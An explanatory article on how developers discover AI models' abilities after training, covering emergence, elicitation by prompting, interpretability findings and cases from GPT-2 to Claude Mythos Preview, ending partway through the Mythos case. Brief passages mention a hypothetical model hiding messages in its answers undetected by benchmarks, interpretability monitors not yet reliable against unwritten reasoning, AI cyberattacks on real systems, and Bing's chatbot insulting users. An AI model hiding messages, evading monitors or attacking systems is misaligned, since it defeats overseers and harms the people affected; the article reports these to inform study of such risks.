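# How developers discover what AI models can do after training them

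## Why a trained model's abilities are not written down in advance

A large language model is a computer system that takes in text and produces text, including translations, summaries, answers to questions and software. Its developers choose the training data, the model's size and the goal of its training, but not each ability that results. They discover many abilities only after training, by testing the model or seeing what people do with it.

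A programmer who writes a conventional translation program writes out its dictionary, its grammar rules and the steps for applying them, so anyone who reads the code can find the lines that deal with French verbs. The code of a language model contains no such lines. It describes a neural network, which is a large arrangement of simple arithmetic units, and a procedure for adjusting it. What the network can do depends on its parameters, the billions of numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another, and the procedure sets their values automatically. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer, 2023) calls the behaviours of language models "discovered, not designed" and points out that researchers can calculate exactly what any single unit will do with a given input, but generally cannot work out from this how the whole model will behave.

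### A model that predicts text and turns out to translate

One example is GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI announced in February 2019. According to *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI trained it "simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet.

The procedure treats a text as a sequence of words or word-parts s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next item, given the items before it, and the probability of the whole text is the product of these:

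p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The loss is the number that training reduces. For a language model, it is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If that probability was one half, the word adds about 0.7 to the total before averaging; if it was one in a hundred, the word adds about 4.6. The training program changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, moves on to more text, and repeats. This long first stage is called pretraining. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) puts the training compute for OpenAI's GPT-3 at roughly 20,000 times that of the original GPT.

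Translation appears nowhere in this loss, but Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) tested GPT-2 on it in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They gave the model a prompt, the text a model receives and then continues. It listed English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French translation, and ended with a new English sentence and an equals sign. Putting solved examples in the prompt, without changing any parameter, is now called few-shot prompting. The researchers scored the output on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The rule here was BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human one.

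GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU translating English into French, slightly worse than replacing words one by one using a bilingual word list. From French into English it scored 11.5, while the best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5. The translations were poor, but the researchers were surprised that GPT-2 could translate at all, because they had deliberately removed non-English pages from its training text. A language detector found only 10 megabytes of French in what remained, about one part in 4,000. Later models did much better. *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that by 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 with eight examples in its prompt roughly matched NLLB, a dedicated translation system, on well-resourced languages.

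After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model, which means training it further on narrower data. If OpenAI had fine-tuned GPT-2 on a million translated sentences, its French would have been unremarkable. Fine-tuning also makes a model easier to use. Bowman explains that a model that has only been pretrained tends to continue an instruction instead of following it.

### How predicting text can produce other abilities

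Part of the explanation is the training data. English web pages contain scraps of translation, such as a remark that "perfume" sounds better in French, followed by "parfum". To predict that last word, a model has to translate. Radford and colleagues argue formally that a translation system minimises the same loss as a language model, but over only part of the sequence, so a model that reached the lowest possible loss on all text would also reach it on the translated parts. No real model gets near that minimum, so the argument shows that learning to translate lowers the loss, but not whether a particular model will learn to do it.

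Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, extends this reasoning to skills with no such direct demonstrations. Predicting the next word accurately requires understanding the text before it, and understanding draws on other cognitive skills, so training a model to predict well indirectly pushes it to acquire them. For example, accurately predicting what a character in a story will say depends on working out what the character wants and distinguishing what has happened from what the character knows has happened. Training never scores this skill, which psychologists call theory of mind, but a model that has it predicts dialogue better. Nolfi compares the process with evolution, in which walking, flying and communication arose as side effects of selection for reproduction, and with experiments in which robots selected only for foraging developed a way of signalling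 to one another.

A skill is less likely to appear when its link to the training goal is more indirect, and Nolfi accepts that this makes the results puzzling. He offers three conditions that could explain them. First, the prediction error is very informative, because any gain or loss of skill changes it. Second, written text is more predictable than, say, the motion of a robot, where tiny differences grow into large ones. Third, there is a huge supply of text to train on.

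This explains a skill only after it has appeared. The same three conditions hold for every skill that helps prediction, so developers cannot use them to work out which skills a model of a given size will have. Nolfi separates that question from the question of which abilities such models could ever acquire. He is more confident about the second, and expects models to acquire only abilities that the people who wrote the text had, since those were enough to write and understand it. He allows that a model might still outperform any individual by combining what many people know. This limit also applies only to learning by prediction. Nolfi contrasts such learning with AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by trial and error against itself and found strategies new to human players. Bowman lists reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, among the standard methods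 for adapting language models after pretraining. The more developers use it, the less they can rely on Nolfi's limit.

### "Not trained for" and "not expected"

Nolfi overstates the case in writing that nobody anticipated such a result. Radford and colleagues set out to test a speculation that a large enough model would pick up tasks demonstrated in ordinary text, and they gathered a varied collection of web pages for that reason. They also knew that an earlier model, built to generate Wikipedia articles, had learned to translate names. They expected abilities of this general kind, but they did not expect the model to pick up French from a collection with almost no French in it.

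So developers may expect an ability that they did not train, and they may also be surprised by one because they did not know the training data was full of examples of it. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, find that researchers use the word "emergent" in several incompatible senses, two of which separate these cases. In the first sense, an ability is emergent if the model saw no relevant training data. In the second, the model may have seen plenty, as long as the developers were unaware of it. Rogers and Luccioni know of no evidence for emergence in the first sense, because nobody has a method for tracing an output back to everything in the training text that might have supported it. If emergence is meant in the second sense, they say, training a language model is a very expensive way to find out what is on the web. A third sense, from a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, depends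 only on model size, and counts an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it.

Translation is one of the few abilities for which researchers have searched the training data for examples. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, searched the 780 billion words and word-parts used to train PaLM, Google's model with 540 billion parameters. They found more than 30 million translated sentence pairs, across all 44 languages they examined, that nobody had included on purpose. To test the effect of these pairs, they trained small versions of PaLM with and without the documents that contained them. Removing these documents, about 0.5% of the training examples, lowered a 1-billion-parameter model's score on translation into English from the best-resourced languages by 7.4 points on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. At 8 billion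 parameters, the loss was mostly 2 to 3 points. Much of the small model's translation ability therefore came from examples that its developers had overlooked. The larger model depended on them less, though the filters were imperfect and probably missed some bilingual text.

### Three kinds of ignorance

When developers are said not to have known what a model could do, this may mean any of three things.

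Developers may have failed to predict an ability before training. Bowman describes a laboratory that pays for a larger model as "buying a mystery box". Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas relating loss to model size, data and compute, forecast how well a future model will predict text overall, but not which tasks it will be able to do.

Developers may have failed to notice an ability because nobody has asked the model to use it, even though an ordinary request would be enough. Holtzman and colleagues imagine a new model that can hide messages inside its answers to other tasks. No benchmark would reveal this ability, because no one would have thought to write one for it.

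Or they may have looked and asked in the wrong way. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, repeated OpenAI's French-to-English test on a version of GPT-3 and, with OpenAI's wording and no examples, got 18.7 BLEU. They then tried a barer prompt, which gave only the word "French", a colon and the sentence, then "English" and a colon. The score rose to 33.3. The parameters were the same in both runs, so the skill must have been there all along. Adding one example to the barer prompt lowered the score to 27.6. Reynolds and McDonell concluded that examples in a prompt often do not teach a task, and serve to locate one that the model has already learned. (OpenAI had reported 38.3 with 64 examples, a test they could not repeat, so their rewording did not beat every few-shot result.)

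A latent capability is an ability that a trained model has but that nobody has yet brought out. Elicitation is the work of bringing it out through prompts, examples, tools or further training. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) observed a latent capability during training. They trained small image-generating networks on large red, large blue and small red shapes, then asked for small blue ones, which the networks had never seen. The ordinary request failed at first, but the researchers could get small blue shapes by directly altering the network's internal values, substantially before the request alone began to work. These were toy networks making tiny images, and Park and colleagues hypothesize that the result extends to large models.

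The three failures call for different remedies. Better forecasting would help with the first and wider testing with the second, but running more tests with the same unsuitable prompt would not help with the third. The failures can also occur separately. Developers may correctly predict an ability but miss it in testing because they used the wrong prompt, or they may fail to predict an ability that appears on the first day of testing. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or direct intervention can bring out, from absent ones, which need new training. A score of zero is especially hard to interpret because it does not show, on its own, which of the two a developer is facing.

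### Ability and tendency

PaLM's translations out of English suffered partly because, under the usual prompt, it often wrote in the wrong language even though it could write in the right one. When Briakou and colleagues named the target language in English, PaLM wrote in that language only 69% of the time. When they named it in the target language itself ("Français" for "French"), the figure was 97%, and quality rose by 14 points on chrF, a 100-point scale that compares runs of characters. With five examples in the prompt, the difference between the two wordings disappeared.

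An ability, or capability, is something a model can do under some input or setup, whether or not it does so by default. A tendency is what it does by default. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, who call tendencies "propensities", give the difference a mathematical form. For an ability of level θ and a task of difficulty b, the chance of success is

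P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

and a sets how sharply success rises. More ability never hurts. For a tendency they multiply two such curves, one rising past a lower limit and one falling past an upper limit, so that success is likely only in between. One of their test questions offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, and both get it wrong even if they can do the arithmetic perfectly. Across six families of models, measures of ability and tendency together predicted success better than either did alone.

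Researchers disagree about what counts as an ability. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin observe in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that the field had hardly examined the concept. *The Master Key Hypothesis* counts a capability as present only if performance holds up across many similar prompts, which would exclude a skill that appears under only one peculiar wording. A looser definition that includes such skills is better for studying what developers have missed, since one user with one working prompt can put an ability to use.

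### What each kind of evidence can show

Only a forecast written down before training directly tests whether a model's abilities can be predicted. Comparisons across model sizes come close, because they show whether an ability could have been predicted from smaller models. Developers' reports of surprise are weaker evidence, because they show that someone did not expect a result but seldom that it was unpredictable.

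Benchmarks reveal unnoticed abilities, but only on tasks that someone thought to include. Holtzman and colleagues doubt that benchmarks could ever have revealed prompting, which people discovered by reading GPT-2's output. Inspecting a network's internals can turn up things no one was looking for, provided the researcher recognises them.

Prompting experiments give the clearest evidence on elicitation. If a new wording, with no examples and no retraining, raises a score well beyond chance, the model already had the ability. A failed prompt is much weaker evidence that the ability is missing, because another prompt might work. Similarly, some studies measure how much ordinary testing misses by having a team try harder on the same model. Whatever extra ability the team finds is a minimum, because another team might find more.

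## Unplanned structure found inside neural networks before large language models

Decades before GPT-2, researchers were finding structure inside trained neural networks that nobody had designed. Each unit of a network computes one number, its activation, from its inputs. Researchers can record every activation as the network processes inputs and look for units whose values track something recognisable, such as the presence of a face. When a trained system acts in a simulated world, they can also watch what it does. With each method, researchers have found structure that the training goal did not specify, although critics have since shown that several of the best-known findings were weaker than they looked.

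### From family trees to word arithmetic

Geoffrey Hinton described an early case in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986). He drew two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 12 people each, and turned them into 104 facts such as "Colin's father is James". He trained a network to name the relative when given a person and a relationship. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked Colin as English or as younger than James. The information about the person then had to pass through a layer of only six units. After training, Hinton examined the connections to these six units and found that one separated the English from the Italians, another tracked a person's generation, and another tracked the branch of the family. He had held back four of the facts from training, and the network got most of them right, choosing among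 24 people each time.

Nobody programmed nationality or generation into the network, but Hinton had designed the task so that these concepts would help, and he knew to look for them. The network had so few units that it worked best when it described people by what they had in common. The two family trees also had the same shape, so it helped to reuse on one what the network had learned from the other.

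The same idea later worked on ordinary text, which nobody had organized into facts beforehand. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues trained several simple networks, including skip-gram, which predicts the words around a given word. Each word has a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. As expected, "France" and "Italy" end up with similar vectors because they occur in similar sentences. More surprisingly, related pairs of words differed in similar ways, with the step from "man" to "woman" much the same as the step from "king" to "queen". In another example, from *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), the vector for "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" is closer to "Paris" than to any other word.

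To answer "man is to woman as king is to what?", the method computes a target vector,

t = king − man + woman

and looks for the word whose vector v has the highest cosine with it:

cos(v, t) = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but invented ones with two are enough to show the steps. If man = (2, 3), woman = (2, 4) and king = (9, 2), then t = (9, 2) − (2, 3) + (2, 4) = (9, 3). With two more words in the vocabulary, the cosines are:

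| Word | Invented vector | Cosine with (9, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| king | (9, 2) | 0.995 |
| queen | (8, 5) | 0.972 |
| man | (2, 3) | 0.789 |
| woman | (2, 4) | 0.707 |
| girl | (1, 4) | 0.537 |

Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector that is still closest to "king". Mikolov and colleagues exclude the question's own words from the search, which leaves "queen" as the answer. They tested the method on 8,869 questions about meaning, such as matching capitals to countries, and 10,675 about grammar, such as forming plurals. Their Skip-gram model, choosing from a vocabulary of 82,000 words, found the exact word for 55% of the meaning questions and 59% of the grammar questions. The analogies were unplanned when an earlier study discovered them, but the team was now designing networks to do well on them.

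Much of the method's accuracy comes from excluding the question's own words as possible answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ran the method without that step. In 93% of cases the closest word was the one in the position of "king", and in another 5% it was the one in the position of "woman". Linzen then restored the exclusion but replaced the arithmetic with taking the nearest neighbour of the starting word. (In the invented example this also gives "queen".) That solved 70% of the plural questions, because the vector of a plural usually lies close to that of its singular. Moving in the opposite direction from the correct one still solved 45% of them. Reversing the questions should make no difference if the steps between words are consistent, but it cut accuracy on American cities and their states from 69% to 17%, probably because many cities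 share one state.

The arithmetic still beat these shortcuts in every category. In one set of vectors it scored 60% overall, 36 percentage points more than taking the nearest neighbour. So the vectors hold some consistent relations, though fewer than the original scores imply. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) compared the arithmetic with people's judgements of how similar two relationships are. The arithmetic matched those judgements better for some kinds of relationship than for others. The paper attributes part of the mismatch to the geometry of vector spaces, which more training text would not change.

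### Detectors for things nobody labelled

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, looked for a single unit that represented a concept. They trained a network with a billion connections to encode and then reconstruct unlabeled frames, one from each of 10 million YouTube videos. They then ran 37,000 test images through the network, about a third of them faces, and measured how well a threshold on each unit's activation separated the faces from the other images.

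The best unit was right 81.7% of the time about whether an image contained a face. Answering "no face" every time would have scored 64.8%, the best unit in an untrained copy of the network scored 67.0%, and the best of 100,000 simple image templates scored 74%. The best unit for cats reached 74.8%, and the best unit for human bodies reached 76.7%.

These figures are well above guessing but far from reliable detection, and they somewhat overstate the units' accuracy because Le and colleagues picked the best unit and the best of 20 thresholds on the test images themselves. They had also set out to learn whether a face detector could arise without labels, and they checked for cats and bodies because both are common on YouTube. The training used no labels, but the search did, so it could find only concepts for which the researchers had collected labelled pictures. In a control experiment, they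 removed the frames in which a standard program found a face and trained the network again. The best unit then scored only 72.5%, which shows that the ability came from examples in the training data that nobody had labelled, as with PaLM and its stray translations.

A network can also learn to detect objects when its labels describe something else. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained a network on 2.4 million photographs to distinguish 205 kinds of place, such as bedrooms and art galleries. They then showed paid online workers the 60 images that most strongly activated each unit, cropped to the part that activated it. The workers named the common theme and marked the images that did not fit. By this measure, 141 of the 256 units in the last layer they tested detected objects. Fifteen units responded to buildings, nine to people, and six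 to different types of lamp.

The objects were mostly those that help tell places apart. The number of units for each type of object correlated at 0.84 with how often that object was the best clue to a scene, but at only 0.54 with how common the object was. Zhou and colleagues also cut regions out of photographs until the network was about to misclassify them, and the bed remained in 87% of the bedrooms. This fits Nolfi's explanation that a network acquires skills that indirectly serve its training goal. Someone who knew which objects distinguish which places could have predicted many of the results.

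Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, argue against calling units "detectors". Looking at a unit's top 60 images measures precision, the share of them that show the object, but not recall, the share of all pictures of the object that activate the unit strongly. In AlexNet, a network trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object, they found a unit whose top 60 images included 59 monarch butterflies. But the test set contained 1,241 monarchs, so those 59 were only 5% of the total, and 72 monarchs did not activate the unit at all. At the activation threshold that best balanced missed monarchs against false alarms, more than 99% of the images above the threshold showed something else.

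That last figure is a harsh measure, because monarchs made up fewer than one in 500 of the images, so even a fairly selective unit would respond mostly to other things. The low recall is harder to explain this way. Gale and colleagues found similar weaknesses in units that other researchers had labelled as bus detectors, including two in networks trained on scenes. They conclude that the butterfly unit responds to unidentified features that are more common in monarchs than in other things. AlexNet recognises monarchs by using many units together, none of which is a butterfly detector on its own.

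### When the network uses what a unit represents

A unit can correlate with a concept without the network using it. The unit may have no effect on later layers, or it may respond to something that often appears with the concept, such as the grass behind a cow. To find out, researchers have to change the unit's activation and see whether the output changes.

Experiments that remove units from image networks have given mixed results. According to Gale and colleagues, Morcos and others (2018) found that highly selective units were not especially important to a network's overall performance, but a later study by Zhou's group found that removing the most selective units hurt recognition of the category they responded to more than recognition of other categories. These results are compatible, because a unit can matter for one category and hardly affect average accuracy across a thousand categories.

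Two years before GPT-2, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a language model with 4,096 units to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, in 82 million Amazon reviews. They chose reviews because they wanted the model to learn sentiment, meaning whether the writer is pleased or displeased. They could not explain why almost all of this information was in one unit. A threshold on that unit sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units.

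They then held the unit at a fixed value while the network generated reviews. At +1 it produced praise ("Best hammock ever!"), and at −1 it produced mostly complaints, with some positive sentences. This showed that the unit affected what the network wrote, though the paper only prints sample reviews and does not score how often the change worked. The unit was useful only where the text resembled the training data. On Yelp reviews, which are about businesses, the network as a whole did slightly worse than a simple classifier based on counts of common phrases, and it was poor at judging whether two image captions had related meanings.

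A successful intervention shows that the network uses a unit, at least on the inputs tested, while a correlation alone shows only that the information is present. Failing to find a unit for a concept shows even less, because a network can spread a concept over many units, none of which is recognizable by itself. Even when the information is present, people may need to do more work before they can use it. Le's network had no output that indicated a face, and it became a face detector only when the researchers read one unit directly and chose a threshold. In that respect, it was an early example of a latent capability.

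### Structure that depends on the set-up

An unplanned structure may owe more to the experimenters' choices than to the task. In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018), Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to track a simulated rat's position from its speed and turning. Rats have grid cells, neurons that fire at points arranged in a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Banino and colleagues mapped where each unit in the network was active and scored how well the map matched itself when rotated by 60 degrees. By this measure, 129 of the 512 units in one layer resembled grid cells. Many readers took this as evidence that the brain has grid cells because they work well for navigation.

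Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete tested that reading in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022) by training more than 11,000 networks on tasks of this kind. Most of the networks learned to track position, but grid-like units appeared only under a narrow range of settings. The most important setting was how the researchers encoded the correct positions that the network had to predict. The designers of Banino's network had made choices that favour grids, although nobody programmed the grids themselves. With other reasonable choices, networks trained on the same task usually navigate without grids. Finding a structure in one network is therefore weak evidence that a network trained slightly differently will have it.

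The last case involves behaviour. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated players to play hide-and-seek in a space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each moment, the hiders received +1 if they were all out of the seekers' sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. The only other incentive was a penalty for straying too far from the play area, so players received no reward for touching objects.

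After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters from boxes and locking them in place. Some 75 million games later, the seekers had learned to push ramps against the shelters and climb in, and after 10 million more the hiders were locking the ramps away at the edge of the area before building. Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies, but by 380 million games the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it across the floor to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let players push themselves along even when they were not standing on the ground, and a box they were gripping moved with them. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes first.

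The researchers had supplied the boxes, the ramps and the ability to grip and lock, so they could expect some tool use. They did not foresee that agents would ride on boxes, which depended on a quirk of the simulator. The reward would not have revealed this behavior. As the researchers point out, a team's reward does not necessarily change when it discovers a skill, and the hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes. The researchers instead tracked each stage by watching games and measuring how far boxes and ramps moved. If they had stopped training at 200 million games, they would have had good reason to believe that the agents had no new strategies left to find.

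The skills did not carry over well to other tasks. On five tests in the same simulated world, such as counting boxes that had passed out of sight, agents trained on hide-and-seek did slightly better than the comparison networks on three and no better on the other two. One of those two was building a shelter around an object, which is close to what the hiders had been doing for hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues suspect that each skill was tied to the game in which it arose. Seeing an agent do something in one setting therefore doesn't show how general the ability is.

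### What inspection reveals in 2026

Interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, has since moved on to large language models. Researchers have traced individual mechanisms in these models, including some that form suddenly during training. For years, the field's most ambitious aim was to explain a whole model this way, which would in principle let developers identify its abilities without having to think of a test for each one.

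The largest interpretability teams have turned away for now from seeking a complete account of how models work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to concentrate on breaking models down into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues, describes that move as a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly.

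Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words have been more successful. One such tool, Anthropic's Jacobian lens, estimates how small changes in a middle layer's activations would affect the model's output, averages this over many positions in text, and uses the average to list the concepts the layer represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present a version that more reliably picks up the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. It does so partly by discarding noisy data and filtering out spurious words, which implies that the original lens sometimes listed concepts the model was not using. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

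Researchers have also returned to studying single units, which many had given up on because one unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that most of these mixed responses can be sorted out, and that units are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. One of its examples is a unit for Colorado that has a rare second role involving tornadoes. A researcher who looked only at the unit's strongest activations might miss that role, the same problem that Gale and colleagues found with the butterfly unit.

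These tools help show which concepts a model is using as it responds to an input, which someone has to supply. Lindsey describes using them after incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and computers, to investigate what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic also runs monitors based on such tools on models in use. They matter more as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which Claude Mythos 5.2 does much better than earlier Claude models. But the team does not yet consider the monitors reliable enough to be a main defence, and none of these methods produces a list of what a model could do if asked.

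## Surprises reported by developers and users, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

Developers have learned of many abilities by trying a model out, or by hearing from someone else who had. These accounts resemble case reports in medicine, in which a doctor describes what happened to one patient. A well-documented case proves that something can happen, but not how often. The evidence behind the best-known AI cases ranges from a remark at a conference to hundreds of scored trials.

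### GPT-2's summaries and GPT-3's websites

Besides translating, GPT-2 summarized articles and answered questions without training for those tasks. To get a summary, Radford and colleagues put "TL;DR:" at the end of an article, an abbreviation of "too long; didn't read" that people online write before a short version of a long text. GPT-2 then produced 100 more words or word-parts, and the researchers kept the first three sentences as the summary. They also tested it on CoQA, a benchmark of conversational questions about passages of text. It scored 55 on F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how far the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer. Radford and colleagues noted that this equalled or beat three of the four comparison systems, although GPT-2 had used none of the benchmark's about 127,000 training examples.

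OpenAI called its results on such tasks "surprising" in its announcement. The researchers seem to have had a good idea of where to look, since they prompted for summaries with "TL;DR", and a model trained on web pages must have seen many summaries introduced that way. Dario Amodei, a co-author of the GPT-2 paper, later told the investor Anjney Midha that at OpenAI, translating from five examples seemed "crazy to us, even though the translation was terrible" (*Improving AI*, Amodei and Midha, 2023). Other people concluded from the same output that OpenAI had built a bad translator. The two groups agreed about what GPT-2 could do but disagreed about whether a larger model would do it well. The later translation scores of GPT-3 and GPT-4 support Amodei's side.

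At a conference in February 2023, Amodei, who had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, made the much-repeated remark that a company has "to deploy it to a million people" before discovering some of the things a model can do. He was talking about GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. He said that OpenAI had found unanticipated abilities while training the model, such as speaking Italian and programming in Python. After the release, the company learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could also make websites in JavaScript, the programming language that makes web pages interactive. *Microsoft's AI chatbot is going off the rails* (De Vynck, Lerman and Tiku, Washington Post, 17 February 2023) reported his comments, and The Day reprinted the article as *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*.

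This is thin evidence by itself. The reporters paraphrase the part about the tweet and identify neither the tweet nor the user, and Amodei was recalling events from more than two years earlier. But he was well placed to know, and his account is specific. OpenAI had not predicted that GPT-3 would write Python, but noticed it during training. By the time of the release, the company knew that the model could program but still didn't know that it could make websites, apparently because nobody there had asked it for one.

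Amodei and Midha give more detail about Python. The conventional wisdom was that language models could not reason at all. GPT-3 wrote simple programs and could have memorised much of what went into them, but it also adapted code to new situations in ways that Amodei believed would not appear anywhere on GitHub, the main site where programmers share their work. OpenAI had made no effort to collect code, but the researchers found that between 0.1% and 1% of the text they had gathered from the web was Python. That is a small share, though at least four times the share of French in GPT-2's training text. As with PaLM's translations, the developers had overlooked relevant examples in the training data, or underestimated how much a model could learn from them.

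On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei compared predicting when a model will learn arithmetic or programming with forecasting the weather on a particular day, which is much harder than forecasting averages. At the conference, he had warned that a company might make a model very good at cyberattacks and "not even know" it had.

The article in which De Vynck and colleagues reported the remark was mostly about a different kind of surprise. Microsoft had just launched a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, and within about a week people with early access were posting conversations in which it insulted users or declared its love for them. The reporters could not verify all of the screenshots, and some users were probably trying to provoke it. People were alarmed more by how the chatbot tended to behave than by what it was able to do. Microsoft focused its response on long conversations, pointing out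 that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages and releasing an update to improve the longer ones. A developer who tested only short exchanges would have had little chance of seeing the problem.

### A video model that solves visual puzzles

Google's Veo 3, released in July 2025, generates short videos from a written prompt and an optional starting image. Two months later, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) that it could perform dozens of visual tasks that normally require specialised software. They gave it a picture, such as a maze, as the first frame, along with an instruction but no solved examples (hence "zero-shot"), and checked whether the resulting eight-second video contained a solution. Veo had been explicitly trained on only one of the perceptual tasks, removing noise from an image, which is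 how video generators of this type learn.

The researchers made 12 videos for each of 62 tasks and judged the results themselves. Success rates varied widely:

| Task | Successful videos |
|---|---|
| Sharpen a blurred photograph | 100% |
| Outline the edges of objects | 92% |
| Complete a 4×4 sudoku | 67% |
| Cover each object in its own flat colour | 33% |
| Guide a mouse through a maze to some cheese | 17% |
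| Pop numbered bubbles in order | 8% |
| Colourise an image | 8% |

Wiedemer and colleagues take any success rate above zero to suggest that the model has the ability, and a rate near 100% to show that it is reliable. One good video out of 12 is therefore enough to suggest an ability, a much more lenient standard than requiring success across many similar prompts. The success rate also depends on how strictly the judges define success. When Veo 3 was asked to show a person retrieving a walnut from an aquarium, the person used a tool in 11 of 12 videos, but something passed through the glass in all but one of those 11.

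Google's interface also includes a language model that rewrites the user's prompt before the video model receives it. The researchers think the sudoku answers probably came from this language model. They found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that can also read images, could not reliably solve mazes, solve symmetry puzzles or steer a robot from the picture alone, so the video model probably did those tasks itself.

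For seven tasks Wiedemer and colleagues took more careful measurements, often counting a problem as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. On mazes with a 5×5 grid, Veo 3 scored 78% by this measure. Veo 2, released only a few months before it, scored 14%. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If all the mazes were equally hard, Veo 3's score of 78% over ten attempts would mean that it solved a maze about 14% of the time on a single attempt. Veo 2's single-attempt rate would be about 1.5%. The improvement is large either way, but 78% is much higher than the success rate a user would see on the first try. Allowing ten attempts also raises the score on another test, in which Veo had to pick out between one and nine animals and line them up in a row. It produced the right number in at least one of ten attempts for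 up to 93% of the pictures, but random guessing between one and nine would reach 69%.

The wording of the prompt affected Veo 3's results even more than it had affected GPT-3's translations. The researchers tried ten ways of asking Veo 3 to complete a symmetrical pattern of randomly coloured squares, and the success rate on a single attempt ranged from 4% to 68%. Veo 3 also separated objects from their background more accurately when the researchers asked for a green background instead of a white one. They suggest this may be because green screens are common in video. If so, footage that nobody had chosen for the purpose helped teach Veo 3 the skill.

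For these reasons, Wiedemer and colleagues treat their scores as lower bounds, even on the tasks that Veo 3 failed. That is reasonable for a score near zero, but some failures were more systematic. In one test, the model saw an object and a reflected or rotated version of it, and had to change a third object in the same way. Veo 3 did worse than chance because it tended to reflect or rotate the object along the wrong axis. Taking the majority answer from ten attempts lowered the score further, so repeating the prompt would not have revealed a hidden skill.

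The researchers went looking for these abilities. They reasoned that because training a large model to predict text had produced a wide range of language skills, training one on video might do the same for vision. Their result was therefore more a hunch that proved correct than an accident. Still, the abilities were in a product that the public could already use.

### What Anthropic reported about Claude Mythos Preview

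The most consequential case so far is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. It turned out to be very good at finding vulnerabilities (flaws that weaken a program's security) and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of those flaws). Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these skills, and attribute them to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working without supervision. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them.

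The figures that attracted the most attention come from a test in which models tried to exploit flaws in the Firefox 147 web browser. Mozilla, the browser's maker, had fixed all of these flaws in the next version. Opus 4.6 produced 2 working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 and achieved partial control in 29 more attempts.

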